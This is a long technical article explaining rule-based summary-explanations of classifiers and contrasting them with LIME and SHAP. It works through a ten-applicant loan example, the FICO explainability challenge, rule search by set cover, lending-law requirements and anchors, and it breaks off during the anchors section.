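# Rule-based summaries of a classifier's decisions: explaining a model by patterns that hold across many cases

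## What a rule-based summary says and how it differs from feature scores

A rule-based summary explains a classifier's output by pointing to a pattern that many of its predictions share. A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or approval or denial for a loan applicant. A case is the person, text or object being classified, and its features are its recorded properties, such as how many payments an applicant has missed. For example, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that the model had also rejected every one of several hundred earlier applicants with heavy card debt and a poor outside credit rating. This summary describes the model's decisions without explaining how the model reached them.

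People want such statements because some decision systems are black boxes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, use this term for systems whose internal logic the user cannot see. A neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees is too big to follow, even with the full code available. A fairly simple credit score is also a black box to the applicant if the company selling it won't publish the formula. In both cases, faults can go unnoticed for a long time. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which nobody could have learned by looking at its correct answers one at a time.

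Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, sort explanations by what the user receives. For tabular data, the types include feature scores, rules, typical examples of a class, and counterfactual explanations, which are changed versions of a case that the model would classify differently. This section compares rules with feature scores because feature scores are so common.

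### Scores for features: LIME and SHAP

Feature attribution splits a single prediction into contributions, one number per feature, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) define it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A positive number means the feature raised the model's output for the class in question, and a negative number means it lowered it. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Both are widely used in finance, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models.

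Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model (a weighted sum of the features) to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the linear model, $z$ an altered copy and $\pi(z)$ its closeness weight, LIME minimizes $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$ over $g$, with a cap on how many features may have a nonzero weight. The feature weights in $g$ are the explanation. A weight of 0.2 on the word "headache" means that, among texts much like this one, the predicted probability is about 0.2 higher when the word is present. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism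 with 94% accuracy. LIME put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between this case's prediction and the average prediction. Start with no features known, so that the best guess is the average. Reveal the features one at a time and note how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The order of revealing can matter, so SHAP averages over all orders:

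$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. A SHAP value of 0.4 means that learning this feature's value raised the expected output by 0.4, averaged over the orders. The values add up exactly to the prediction minus the average. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features in general, though there are shortcuts for some kinds of model. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee show that the whole formula shrinks to weight × (value − average value).

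Outside such special cases the numbers are estimates, and not always good ones. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes an attribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it", which seems about right. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a test on a transparent model whose true feature importances could be read directly. The ranking from KernelSHAP, a general-purpose sampling version of SHAP, had a correlation (Kendall's τ) with the true ranking of 0.72 at 25 samples and 0.87 at 500. The correlation for LIME stayed near 0.63 at every sample size. About six of LIME's ten strongest features were also in the true top ten (a Jaccard index of 0.45). LIME's weights also change from one run to the next because it samples at random.

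### Rules and the numbers attached to them

A rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", followed by the class that the model predicts when all of them hold. An example is "If the applicant has missed at least one payment and card use is over 70%, then denial". The format is much older than explainable AI. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, trace it to association-rule mining, a 1990s technique for finding regularities in databases. Someone mining loan records might look for conditions that go with actual defaults, whereas a rule that summarises a loan model describes the model's predictions. The denial rule above can therefore be true of the model even if most of the applicants it covers would have repaid.

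Three quantities describe a rule. Its support is the number of recorded cases that satisfy its conditions. Its coverage is the share of cases in a stated population that satisfy them. Its precision is the share of the satisfying cases for which the model predicts the class the rule names. Papers use these terms differently. Rorseth and colleagues, for example, define support as a proportion and, following the database literature, call precision "confidence". The population also varies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, measure coverage and precision on artificially altered cases, so a precision of 95% there does not mean the same thing as a precision of 95% on a bank's past applicants.

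A rule gives no information about cases that fail its conditions. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) define a rule as a function that returns one class when the conditions hold and the other class when they don't, which looks like a prediction for every case. But when they check a rule against the model, they look only for cases that satisfy the conditions and received the opposite prediction, so a denied applicant who fails the conditions of a rule for denial doesn't count against it.

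A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the predictions of a complex one, such as a small decision tree trained on the outputs of a neural network. It returns a class for every case, and its fidelity is the share of cases on which it gives the same prediction as the complex model. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a surrogate with perfect fidelity also reproduces the complex model's mistakes. LIME's linear model is a surrogate too, but only for the neighbourhood of one case.

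### Ten loan applicants

Suppose ten people apply for loans from a lender. Its model gives each applicant 2 points for each missed payment, plus 1 point if their card use is over 70% of the limit, and denies the loan if the score is at least 3. The lender also keeps years of credit history on file, but the model doesn't use it.

| Applicant | Missed payments | Card use over 70% | Years of history | Score | Decision |
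|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 2 | 3 | denied |
| 2 | 2 | no | 3 | 4 | denied |
| 3 | 2 | yes | 4 | 5 | denied |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 3 | 3 | denied |
| 5 | 1 | no | 9 | 2 | approved |
| 6 | 0 | yes | 8 | 1 | approved |
| 7 | 0 | no | 12 | 0 | approved |
| 8 | 0 | no | 7 | 0 | approved |
| 9 | 1 | yes | 10 | 3 | denied |
| 10 | 0 | yes | 15 | 1 | approved |

We can explain applicant 1's decision with the short SHAP formula, which applies because the score is linear. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the average value is 0.8 for missed payments and 0.6 for card use. Missed payments get 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, card use gets 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4, and history gets 0 because its weight is zero. The total of 0.8 is the gap between applicant 1's score of 3 and the average score of 2.2.

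For the same applicant, consider three rules that end in denial.

| Conditions | Applicants covered | Support | Coverage | Denied | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one missed payment and card use over 70% | 1, 3, 4, 9 | 4 | 40% | 4 | 100% |
| History of 4 years or less | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 40% | 4 | 100% |
| At least one missed payment | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 6 | 60% | 5 | 83% |

Without the card-use condition, the rule covers two more people, one of whom, applicant 5, got the loan. Shorter rules tend to cover more cases and have more exceptions. The payment-and-card rule and the history rule have no exceptions among the ten applicants, so each could serve as what Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, call a summary-explanation. They added "summary" because they think "explanation" alone implies too much.

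The two rules have the same support and the same precision, but only the payment-and-card rule follows from the formula. Anybody with a missed payment and card use over 70% scores at least 2 + 1 = 3, so that rule holds for every possible applicant. The history rule holds because, among these ten applicants, the people with short histories happen to have missed payments. If an eleventh applicant had two years of history, no missed payments and low card use, the score would be 0, the loan would be approved, and the history rule's precision would fall to 80%. Rudin and Shaposhnik acknowledge this limitation. They give the example that all 500 individuals with under five years of credit history received a prediction of default, and note that this statement would be true whether or not the model uses the length of the history.

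The word "global" is confusing in this literature because papers use it in at least three ways. Rudin and Shaposhnik, and Chen and colleagues, use "global model" to mean the classifier, which applies to everyone; in the example it is the scoring formula. They call a rule "local" because an algorithm picks it for one person, even though it also covers other people. The payment-and-card rule, picked for applicant 1, also covers applicants 3, 4 and 9. Applicant 2, whose card use is low, needs a different rule, such as "at least two missed payments", which covers applicants 2 and 3. Guidotti and colleagues call interpretability global when a person can follow the model's whole logic, and local when a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. A summary rule fits neither definition neatly, because it starts from one decision but describes many. In Rudin and Shaposhnik's title,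 "globally consistent" means that no recorded case contradicts the rule.

### How each can mislead

An attribution explains one prediction and doesn't list the other cases it applies to. Applicants 1, 6 and 10 all have +0.4 for card use, but the model approved applicants 6 and 10 because their clean payment records contribute −1.6. The model also approved applicant 5, who has the same +0.4 for missed payments as applicant 1. A reader who has all the numbers can add them up if the score is linear, but in a more complicated model a feature's contribution can change sign from case to case, and the scores don't show where that happens.

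Two years after introducing LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in *Anchors* that its explanations of single cases can mislead readers about other cases. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. When LIME explains a positive prediction for a sentence containing "not bad", it gives "not" a positive weight. That weight is reasonable for that sentence, but a reader who applies it to a sentence containing "not good" will get the prediction wrong. Müller (2025) also faults explanations of single cases for generalising poorly, and combines them into rule sets for a whole model. A rule with the conditions "contains 'not'" and "contains 'bad'" applies only to texts with both words, so its limits are explicit.

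The attributions also depend on choices that the numbers don't show. The model gives a missed payment twice the weight of high card use, but both score 0.4 because applicant 1 is only 0.2 above the average for missed payments and 0.4 above it for card use. The equal scores therefore don't mean that the two features matter equally to the model. Comparing applicant 1 with the five approved applicants instead, whose averages are 0.2 and 0.4, gives attributions of 1.6 and 0.6. Both pairs are valid, since the first explains the distance from the average applicant and the second the distance from the average approved applicant. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

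Feature scores, like rules, can highlight a feature the model doesn't use. The short formula treats the features as unrelated, but among the ten applicants, short histories go with missed payments. Another way to find the expected score given some known features is to average over the applicants who share them, with history recorded as "4 years or less" or "more". Before anything is known about applicant 1, the expected score is 2.2. Once we know only that the history is short, it rises to 3.75, because the four people with short histories scored 3, 4, 5 and 3. Averaging over all orders of revealing the features gives history 0.73, card use 0.18 and missed payments −0.11. The total is still 0.8, but nearly all of it now goes to history, which the model doesn't use, and missed payments seem to have helped the applicant. Both calculations are called SHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that the two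 ways of defining the expected prediction agree only when the features are independent, and that TreeSHAP, the version for tree ensembles, has two settings that give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

Rules are easier to check than feature scores. Testing the payment-and-card rule means finding the four people in the table who satisfy it and looking at their decisions, which requires only the recorded cases and the model's predictions for them. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP run the model on artificial cases, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* points out that an adversary can exploit this to fool both methods. A customer can also refute a rule with a counterexample, which would be hard to do with a score of 0.4. If the lender tells applicant 1 that the reason was "at least one missed payment", applicant 5 is a counterexample. Chen and colleagues worry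 about customers who object that somebody else satisfied the rule and wasn't denied.

But a rule can pass every check and still mislead people about what to change. Anyone with the table can confirm that the model denied everyone with a history of 4 years or less, and applicant 1 could take this as advice to wait. Waiting would leave applicant 1 in the same position as applicant 9, who was denied with one missed payment, high card use and ten years of history. Here the ordinary attribution is the better guide, because it gives history a zero and gives applicants 1 and 9 identical scores. Bringing card use down to 70% or below would help applicant 1 by lowering the score to 2. The payment-and-card rule suggests this change but doesn't guarantee approval, since a person can fall outside the rule and still be denied, as applicant 2 was.

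Fidelity doesn't expose the problem either. We can turn each of the three rules into a surrogate by having it approve everyone it doesn't cover. The payment-and-card surrogate then disagrees with the model on applicant 2, the history surrogate on applicant 9, and the missed-payment surrogate on applicant 5. Each makes one error in ten, so all three have a fidelity of 90%, even though the history surrogate is built entirely on a feature the model doesn't use. A comparison in which only history changes can tell them apart. Applicants 1 and 9 happen to provide one, but most people in a lender's files have no such match, so somebody has to run the model on an altered case.

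## Loan decisions: rules that no past case contradicts

A reader can find rules for ten loan applicants by eye, but a lender with thousands of past decisions needs a program to search for them. One such program came from a public competition. In December 2017 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities, as Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* reported. Newer kinds of model were expected to predict better than FICO's traditional scores, but American lenders have to give rejected applicants their reasons, and FICO wrote that "without explanations, these algorithms cannot meet regulatory requirements."

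### The FICO challenge

FICO released about 10,000 real, anonymous applications from homeowners who wanted to borrow between $5,000 and $150,000 against their homes. Each application came with 23 features from credit-bureau files, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. Contestants had to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within two years of opening the account. About half did. FICO also wanted the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain features changed, so that, for example, a longer credit history would never make an applicant look riskier.

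Most contestants built a black box and then a separate explanation of it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built a model that a person can read. They sorted the 23 features into ten groups of one to four related features, such as everything to do with late payments. Within a group, each feature earns points according to the range its value falls in. One feature is an outside risk estimate, a score from another source that condenses several markers of risk, with higher values for safer borrowers. An estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points, one from 64 to 70 adds 1.017, and one of 81 or more takes away 1.094. The model turns each group's points into a probability of default and then combines the ten probabilities into a final one:

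$$r_k(x) = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{p \in \text{group } k} f_p(x_p)\Big), \qquad r(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k\, r_k(x)\Big)$$

Here $f_p(x_p)$ is the number of points for feature $p$, $\alpha_k$ is the nonnegative weight of group $k$, $b$ and the $b_k$ are constants, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A person who gets 1.799 points for the outside estimate gets a probability of 81.9% from that group alone.

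In tests that Chen and colleagues published in 2021, this model correctly classified 73.8% of the people who were not in its training data. None of the black boxes tested was more accurate on these data. Neural networks that used the same ranges scored between 70.5% and 73.1%, and the best of the other black boxes scored 73.2%.

FICO gave prizes to teams from IBM, Duke and New York University. The overall winner was chosen by testing how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long they took to work through. Chen and colleagues, the Duke entrants, describe this test with some frustration. Judges had to work out the model's predictions for four applicants from partial explanations. They couldn't use the contestants' interactive displays or check whether an explanation matched its model, so a badly fitting explanation could still score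 well. FICO then ran its own evaluation, by criteria that Chen and colleagues never learned, and ranked their entry first.

### What the rules added

Since anyone can follow the model's arithmetic from beginning to end, it doesn't need a rule to explain it. Chen and colleagues offered rules as an optional extra, whose purpose was "only to show patterns in its predictions". Their standard example is the person listed as Observation 6, for whom the model predicts a high risk of default. The display shows this rule:

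- the outside risk estimate is 63 or less, and
- the balance on cards and other revolving credit is at least 73% of the limit.

All 700 people in the file who meet both conditions, 7.1% of the total, received a prediction of high risk. (The 2018 paper prints the conditions as "less than 63" and "more than 73". The 2021 version fits the model better, because the model's own lowest range for the outside estimate ends at 63.)

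Rules can also summarise favourable predictions. The model predicts low risk for all 294 people who have an outside estimate of 81 or more and no usable record of a recent credit inquiry. The missing record is a separate condition because the model treats a missing value as information.

These rules would make poor substitutes for the model. Suppose we used the Observation 6 rule as a classifier and called everyone it doesn't cover low-risk. If the model puts about half of the people in each class, the rule would agree with it on the 700 people the rule covers and on the low-risk half, or roughly 57% of the file. It would miss the thousands of people the model classifies as high-risk for other reasons.

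Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about a rival entry from IBM, a short set of yes-or-no rules that served as the model itself. They object that it left out late payments and the age of accounts, and that borrowers might worry on learning that a lender had disregarded most of their credit history. It also ranked people by risk much less accurately. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, it rated the defaulter as riskier about 62% of the time, against about 81% for the Duke model. The Observation 6 rule also leaves out late payments and the age of accounts, but it only summarises the Duke model, which still uses them to make the decision. That defence works as long as nobody mistakes the summary for the model. Chen and colleagues accept this, and call such rules useful when people don't falsely describe them as explaining the mechanism.

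### Three conditions

Rudin and Shaposhnik, who were both on the Duke team, set out the general method in a working paper in 2019. Their definition of a summary-explanation has three conditions:

1. **Relevance.** The person whose decision needs explaining satisfies the rule, and the rule ends in the class that the model predicted for that person.
2. **Consistency on past cases.** No recorded case satisfies the rule and received a different prediction.
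3. **Interpretability.** The summary belongs to a family of models simple enough for people to understand.

A computer can check relevance and consistency by going through a table row by row. Interpretability is a matter of judgement, as Rudin and Shaposhnik say. Their definition would also allow other simple models, such as small decision trees, but they use rules and measure complexity by the number of conditions.

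Chen and colleagues show what can go wrong without such requirements. A credit agency might congratulate a customer on using little credit and, in the same set of notices, warn that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. The customer can't tell whether to open another account. Summary-explanations can't conflict in this way, because every rule for a given person has to end in the class the model predicted. As a result, a rejected applicant isn't told about the points in their favour.

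Consistency also makes rules easier to compare. A rule with no exceptions disagrees with the model only on people in the same class whom it doesn't cover, so each additional person it covers removes one disagreement. Among consistent rules, the one with the largest support therefore has the highest fidelity. This leaves the search with two goals to trade off, few conditions and large support.

### Finding the fewest conditions

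Suppose first that every feature is a yes-or-no condition, such as "outside estimate of 63 or less". A rule for a rejected applicant combines conditions that the applicant meets. It needs enough of them that everyone the model approved fails at least one. The shortest rule is the one that does this with the fewest conditions.

Mathematicians know this as the minimum set cover problem. Given a list of elements and a number of sets that each contain some of them, the task is to choose as few sets as possible so that every element is in at least one. Here the elements are the approved people, and each condition corresponds to the set of approved people who fail it. Let $b_p$ be 1 if condition $p$ goes into the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_{i,p}$ be 1 if person $i$ meets condition $p$ and 0 otherwise. The program then solves

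$$\min \sum_{p} b_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{p} b_p\,\mathbb{1}[x_{i,p}=0] \ge 1 \ \text{ for every person } i \text{ with the opposite prediction,}$$

where $p$ runs only over conditions that the applicant meets. The left side of the constraint counts the chosen conditions that person $i$ fails, and the count has to reach at least one.

Finding the shortest rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Rudin and Shaposhnik prove this by showing that a fast method for finding the shortest rule would also solve every set cover problem quickly. Each element in the set cover problem becomes a person with the opposite prediction to the applicant's, and each set becomes a condition. The applicant meets every condition, and a person fails a condition exactly when the set contains that person's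 element. Adding a condition to the rule therefore excludes just the people whose elements are in that set. The rule must exclude everyone with the opposite prediction, so the shortest rule gives the fewest sets that together contain every element.

The difficulty is mostly theoretical at this scale. Software for integer programming, which optimises a formula over whole-number choices, usually solves the problem for 10,000 applicants in seconds. For bigger files there is a greedy shortcut, which keeps adding whichever condition excludes the most people still left. Its rules can be longer than necessary. The textbook guarantee is that they exceed the minimum by at most a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of people to exclude, which for 5,000 people is a factor of about 8.5. (Rudin and Shaposhnik write the logarithm of the number of features, which doesn't seem to be the standard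 result.)

### Covering more people

The shortest rule may cover hardly anyone. To raise its support, the program needs a second set of yes-or-no variables. For each person $i$ who received the same prediction as the applicant, let $r_i$ be 1 if the rule covers that person. The program then maximises

$$w_s \sum_i r_i - w_c \sum_p b_p$$

where $w_s$ is the reward for each person covered and $w_c$ the charge for each condition. With $w_s = 1$ and $w_c = 10$, a rule with one more condition is worth having only if it covers more than ten extra people. The requirement to exclude everyone with the opposite prediction stays in place, and there is a cap on the number of conditions. A further constraint stops the program from counting people it hasn't covered:

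$$\sum_p b_p\,\mathbb{1}[x_{i,p}=0] \le M(1-r_i)$$

$M$ is at least the number of available conditions. If $r_i$ is 1, the right side is zero, so person $i$ can't fail any of the chosen conditions. If $r_i$ is 0, the constraint has no effect.

A longer rule can cover more people than a shorter one, even though adding a condition to a given rule can only shrink the group that satisfies it. The program allows no exceptions, so a rule's conditions must together exclude every approved person. If there are only two conditions, both have to be strict, but with three, each can be looser. Chen and colleagues give an example with three conditions: an outside estimate of 71 or less, a credit inquiry within about the past month, and at most 84% of accounts free of late payments. This rule covers 812 people, over a hundred more than the two-condition rule for Observation 6, and its limit on the outside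 estimate is much less strict.

### Numbers instead of yes-or-no conditions

Most credit features are numbers, so the program has to choose thresholds as well as features. Rudin and Shaposhnik split this task in two. We can picture a rule as a box in the space of features, open on some sides, with the applicant inside and everyone with the opposite prediction outside. If we move each wall in until it touches the applicant, the box still excludes all those people and has the same number of walls. The program can therefore find the shortest rule by setting every threshold to the applicant's own value and choosing only which features to use, which is again a set cover problem.

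Once the program has the features, it relaxes their thresholds one recorded value at a time. It discards any rule that covers someone with the opposite prediction and keeps the rule that covers the most people. Because several combinations of features may tie for the shortest rule, the program repeats this for a number of them and returns the rule with the largest support.

We can run the procedure by hand on applicant 1 from the ten-applicant example, who has one missed payment, card use over 70% and two years of credit history. The rule has to exclude the approved applicants (5, 6, 7, 8 and 10).

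| Condition at applicant 1's own value | Approved applicants it excludes |
|---|---|
| At least one missed payment | 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| Card use over 70% | 5, 7, 8 |
| History of at most 2 years | 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 |

The history condition excludes all five by itself, so the shortest rule is "history of at most 2 years", which covers only applicant 1. Raising the limit to 3 years adds applicants 2 and 4, and raising it to 4 years adds applicant 3. The next value in the table is 7 years, for applicant 8, whom the model approved. The program therefore stops at 4 years, where the rule has a support of 4.

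The shortest rule therefore names a feature that the lender's model ignores. The rule about missed payments and card use also covers four people but needs two conditions. No consistent rule of any length can cover more than four, because any rule that covers all five denied applicants also covers applicant 5. So if the program penalizes a second condition at all, it will choose the history rule.

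Applicant 9 also has one missed payment and high card use, but ten years of history. For this applicant, no single condition excludes all the approved applicants. Of the two-condition rules that do, the one about missed payments and card use has the largest support. So applicants 1 and 9 receive different explanations, even though the model scored them identically and denied them for the same reasons. The program never runs the model on a new case, so even an outsider with only a list of past decisions can use it on any classifier.

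### Nearly 400,000 rules

Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method at full size on 9,871 of the FICO applications. They trained eight kinds of classifier: nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and three versions of the support vector machine. Each was about 71% to 73% accurate, averaged over several ways of preparing the data. They then generated 394,940 rules, or about forty per applicant, which took three machines around two weeks. These figures come from their 2019 working paper; a longer version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023.

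The version for numerical features did best. Its rules averaged 2.14 conditions, with 95% having three or fewer, and their mean support was 1,020, about a tenth of the file. Each rule took less than 30 seconds to find. When the researchers converted the features into yes-or-no conditions beforehand, the rules averaged just under three conditions and a support of 778. Finding the shortest of these rules usually took under 15 seconds, but the search for larger support was limited to a minute, so some of the rules it found may not have the largest support possible. Rudin and Shaposhnik advise against converting the features when there is a choice.

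The rules remained good for all eight classifiers, including nearest neighbours, which classifies people by looking up the most similar past cases and has no weights or formula that a rule could reflect.

An individual applicant's rule may have far less support than the average suggests. A tenth of the rules for numerical features covered 29 people or fewer, and a twentieth covered 13 or fewer. An applicant with an unusual record may hear that the model treated about a dozen similar people the same way, compared with a thousand for someone with an ordinary bad record. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023) criticize the whole approach, arguing that short rules without exceptions typically have little support, if they exist at all. They prefer to allow some exceptions.

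Longer rules help a good deal. Chen and colleagues tested this on their own model by finding the smallest number of conditions for each applicant, then allowing up to two more.

| What the program looked for | Average number of conditions | Share of rules covering fewer than 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest conditions | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Largest support, no extra conditions | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Largest support, one extra condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
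| Largest support, two extra conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Half of the improvement at the first step comes from rules that are no longer than before, because the program had been returning the first shortest rule it found, regardless of how many people it covered. After that, each reduction adds about 0.7 or 0.8 of a condition on average. Going from 2.9 conditions to 4.4 makes a rule noticeably harder to take in, so it seems sensible to use longer rules only for the people who need them. The Duke display does this by showing the shortest rule it can find with a support above 10.

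If that fails, the program tries again with a minimum support of 5, and if that fails too, it shows an error message. Chen and colleagues defend the message as useful feedback. It means that no short pattern describes the model's behaviour around this applicant, which gives the loan officer a reason to treat the prediction with more care. This is a fair point for the loan officer, but the applicant still wants an answer.

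### Showing similar people

A rule can also select past cases to compare with the current one. The Duke display counts how many yes-or-no features the applicant shares with each person who satisfies the applicant's rule, then shows the five closest matches. Outside estimates of 73 and 75 count as a match because they fall in the same range of the scoring model.

In one published example, the applicant has an outside estimate of 61, an average account age of 29 months and a late payment 7 months ago. The five people listed underneath have outside estimates between 56 and 63 and late payments between 7 and 15 months ago. The model predicted default for all five, and four of them did fall badly behind.

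Chen and colleagues intend this list as a way for users to check a prediction by hand, but the check is rather one-sided. The rule has no exceptions, so everybody on the list must have received the same prediction as the applicant. The list can never include a near-identical person classified as low-risk, which is the case a rejected applicant would most like to know about. The column of actual outcomes is more informative, because the selection doesn't force those to agree. In the example, it shows one person whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

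### Reasons the law will accept

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A statement that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to the "factors actually scored" and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

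The history rule for applicant 1 is the best by the program's standards, but it fails this test because the lender's model doesn't score credit history. The lender could fix this problem by deleting every feature the model doesn't use from the table before the search. The program would then return the rule about missed payments and card use, the two factors the model scores.

Deleting unused features doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are principal reasons. Suppose the lender's model also added a hundredth of a point for each year an applicant's history fell short of 20 years. None of the ten decisions would change, but the program would choose the history rule again. History would now be a scored factor, yet it would have contributed almost nothing to the denial. In a model with 23 features, a two-condition rule could also easily miss a principal reason, because the program stops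 adding conditions once it has excluded everyone with the opposite prediction, even if other factors also counted against the applicant.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons, but doesn't require either. Both report the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, taken either among people who only just passed or among all applicants. Any other method has to produce substantially similar results. For a simple scoring model, the comparison with all applicants is the same calculation as the short SHAP formula, so the reasons for applicant 1 would be missed payments and card use, but not history. Feature attribution is therefore well suited to American lending notices, while a summary rule is acceptable only when it happens to give the same factors.

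The Duke entry has a more suitable tool for this purpose, a list of the four risk factors that add most to an applicant's score. For a sample applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, two of the four concern late payments and the other two apply different thresholds to the average age of accounts, so the list really gives three reasons. The list comes from the model's weights, so it can't include a factor the model ignores. It is also available for every applicant, including the few for whom the search finds no acceptable rule. A lender could send the list as its legal statement of reasons and add the rule as background.

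The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled on what this right covers in case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a firm claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

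A summary rule is concise and intelligible, but it seems unlikely to satisfy the ruling by itself. It describes a pattern in the outcomes, and Rudin and Shaposhnik state that it need not reflect the procedure that produced them. The court suggested that it might be adequate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Rudin and Shaposhnik propose something similar, in which the program looks for a rule about favourable predictions. For instance, it might find that the model expected repayment from all 500 people with more than five years of history and a balance under $5,000. The applicant can then see what to work towards.

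Among the ten applicants, the model approved everyone with no missed payments. The scoring formula guarantees that it always will, because such a person can score at most 1 point. The model also approved everyone with a history of 12 years or more. No past case contradicts either rule, but waiting to build a longer history would not change applicant 1's score.

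## Anchors: rules found by varying a single case

The search for loan rules needs a file of past applicants who have a few features in common. Many classifiers have no such file, because two film reviews rarely share more than a few words and two photographs almost never match. Ribeiro and colleagues instead create comparison cases by altering copies of the one case that needs explaining. Their program searches for a small set of features that keeps the prediction the same however the other features change. They call the resulting rule an anchor. Chen and colleagues cite this work when they describe explanations by shared patterns as popular, and Sarpong and Commey note that anchors are a common baseline in tests of feature attribution.

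Ribeiro and colleagues developed anchors to address the "not bad" problem, in which LIME gives "not" a positive weight in one film review and so misleads readers about other reviews. The anchor for that review is "contains 'not' and 'bad'". They want to prevent such mistakes because they judge understanding by "human precision", the share of a person's confident predictions about the model that turn out to be right. They argue that someone who keeps making confident mistakes hasn't understood the model.

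Let $x$ be the case, $f$ the classifier and $z$ an altered copy. A rule $A$ is an anchor for $x$ if $x$ satisfies it and

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z\mid A)}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(z)=f(x)]\big] \ge \tau$$

where $D(z\mid A)$ is the distribution of altered copies that still satisfy $A$. The indicator is 1 when the copy gets the same class as the original and 0 when it doesn't, so the left side is the rule's precision, measured on altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. In their text example, the copies keep "not" and "bad" and replace other words with similar words of the same part of speech.

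A rule that lists every feature of the case always qualifies, since it leaves nothing to alter, but it is useless for predicting anything else. Among the rules that qualify, the program therefore wants the one with the largest coverage, meaning the share of copies that satisfy the rule when nothing is held fixed:

$$\max_A \ \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

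The requirement is probabilistic because the program can only estimate precision from samples. With $\delta = 0.05$, it allows a 5% risk of being wrong about whether a rule reaches the threshold.

### The search

A sentence of 20 different words has over a million possible word combinations, too many to test, so the program starts with an empty rule, which covers every case, and adds one condition at a time.

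We can follow this on applicant 1 from the ten-applicant example, who has one missed payment, card use over 70% and a short credit history. For tables, the program keeps the chosen features at the applicant's values and takes the rest from a random row of the data. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a forerunner of the method, describes this procedure. With only ten rows, we can calculate every precision exactly.

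| Features held at applicant 1's values | Copies denied | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Short history | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Card use over 70% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| One missed payment | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Short history and card use over 70% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Short history and one missed payment | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| One missed payment and card use over 70% | 10 of 10 | 100% |

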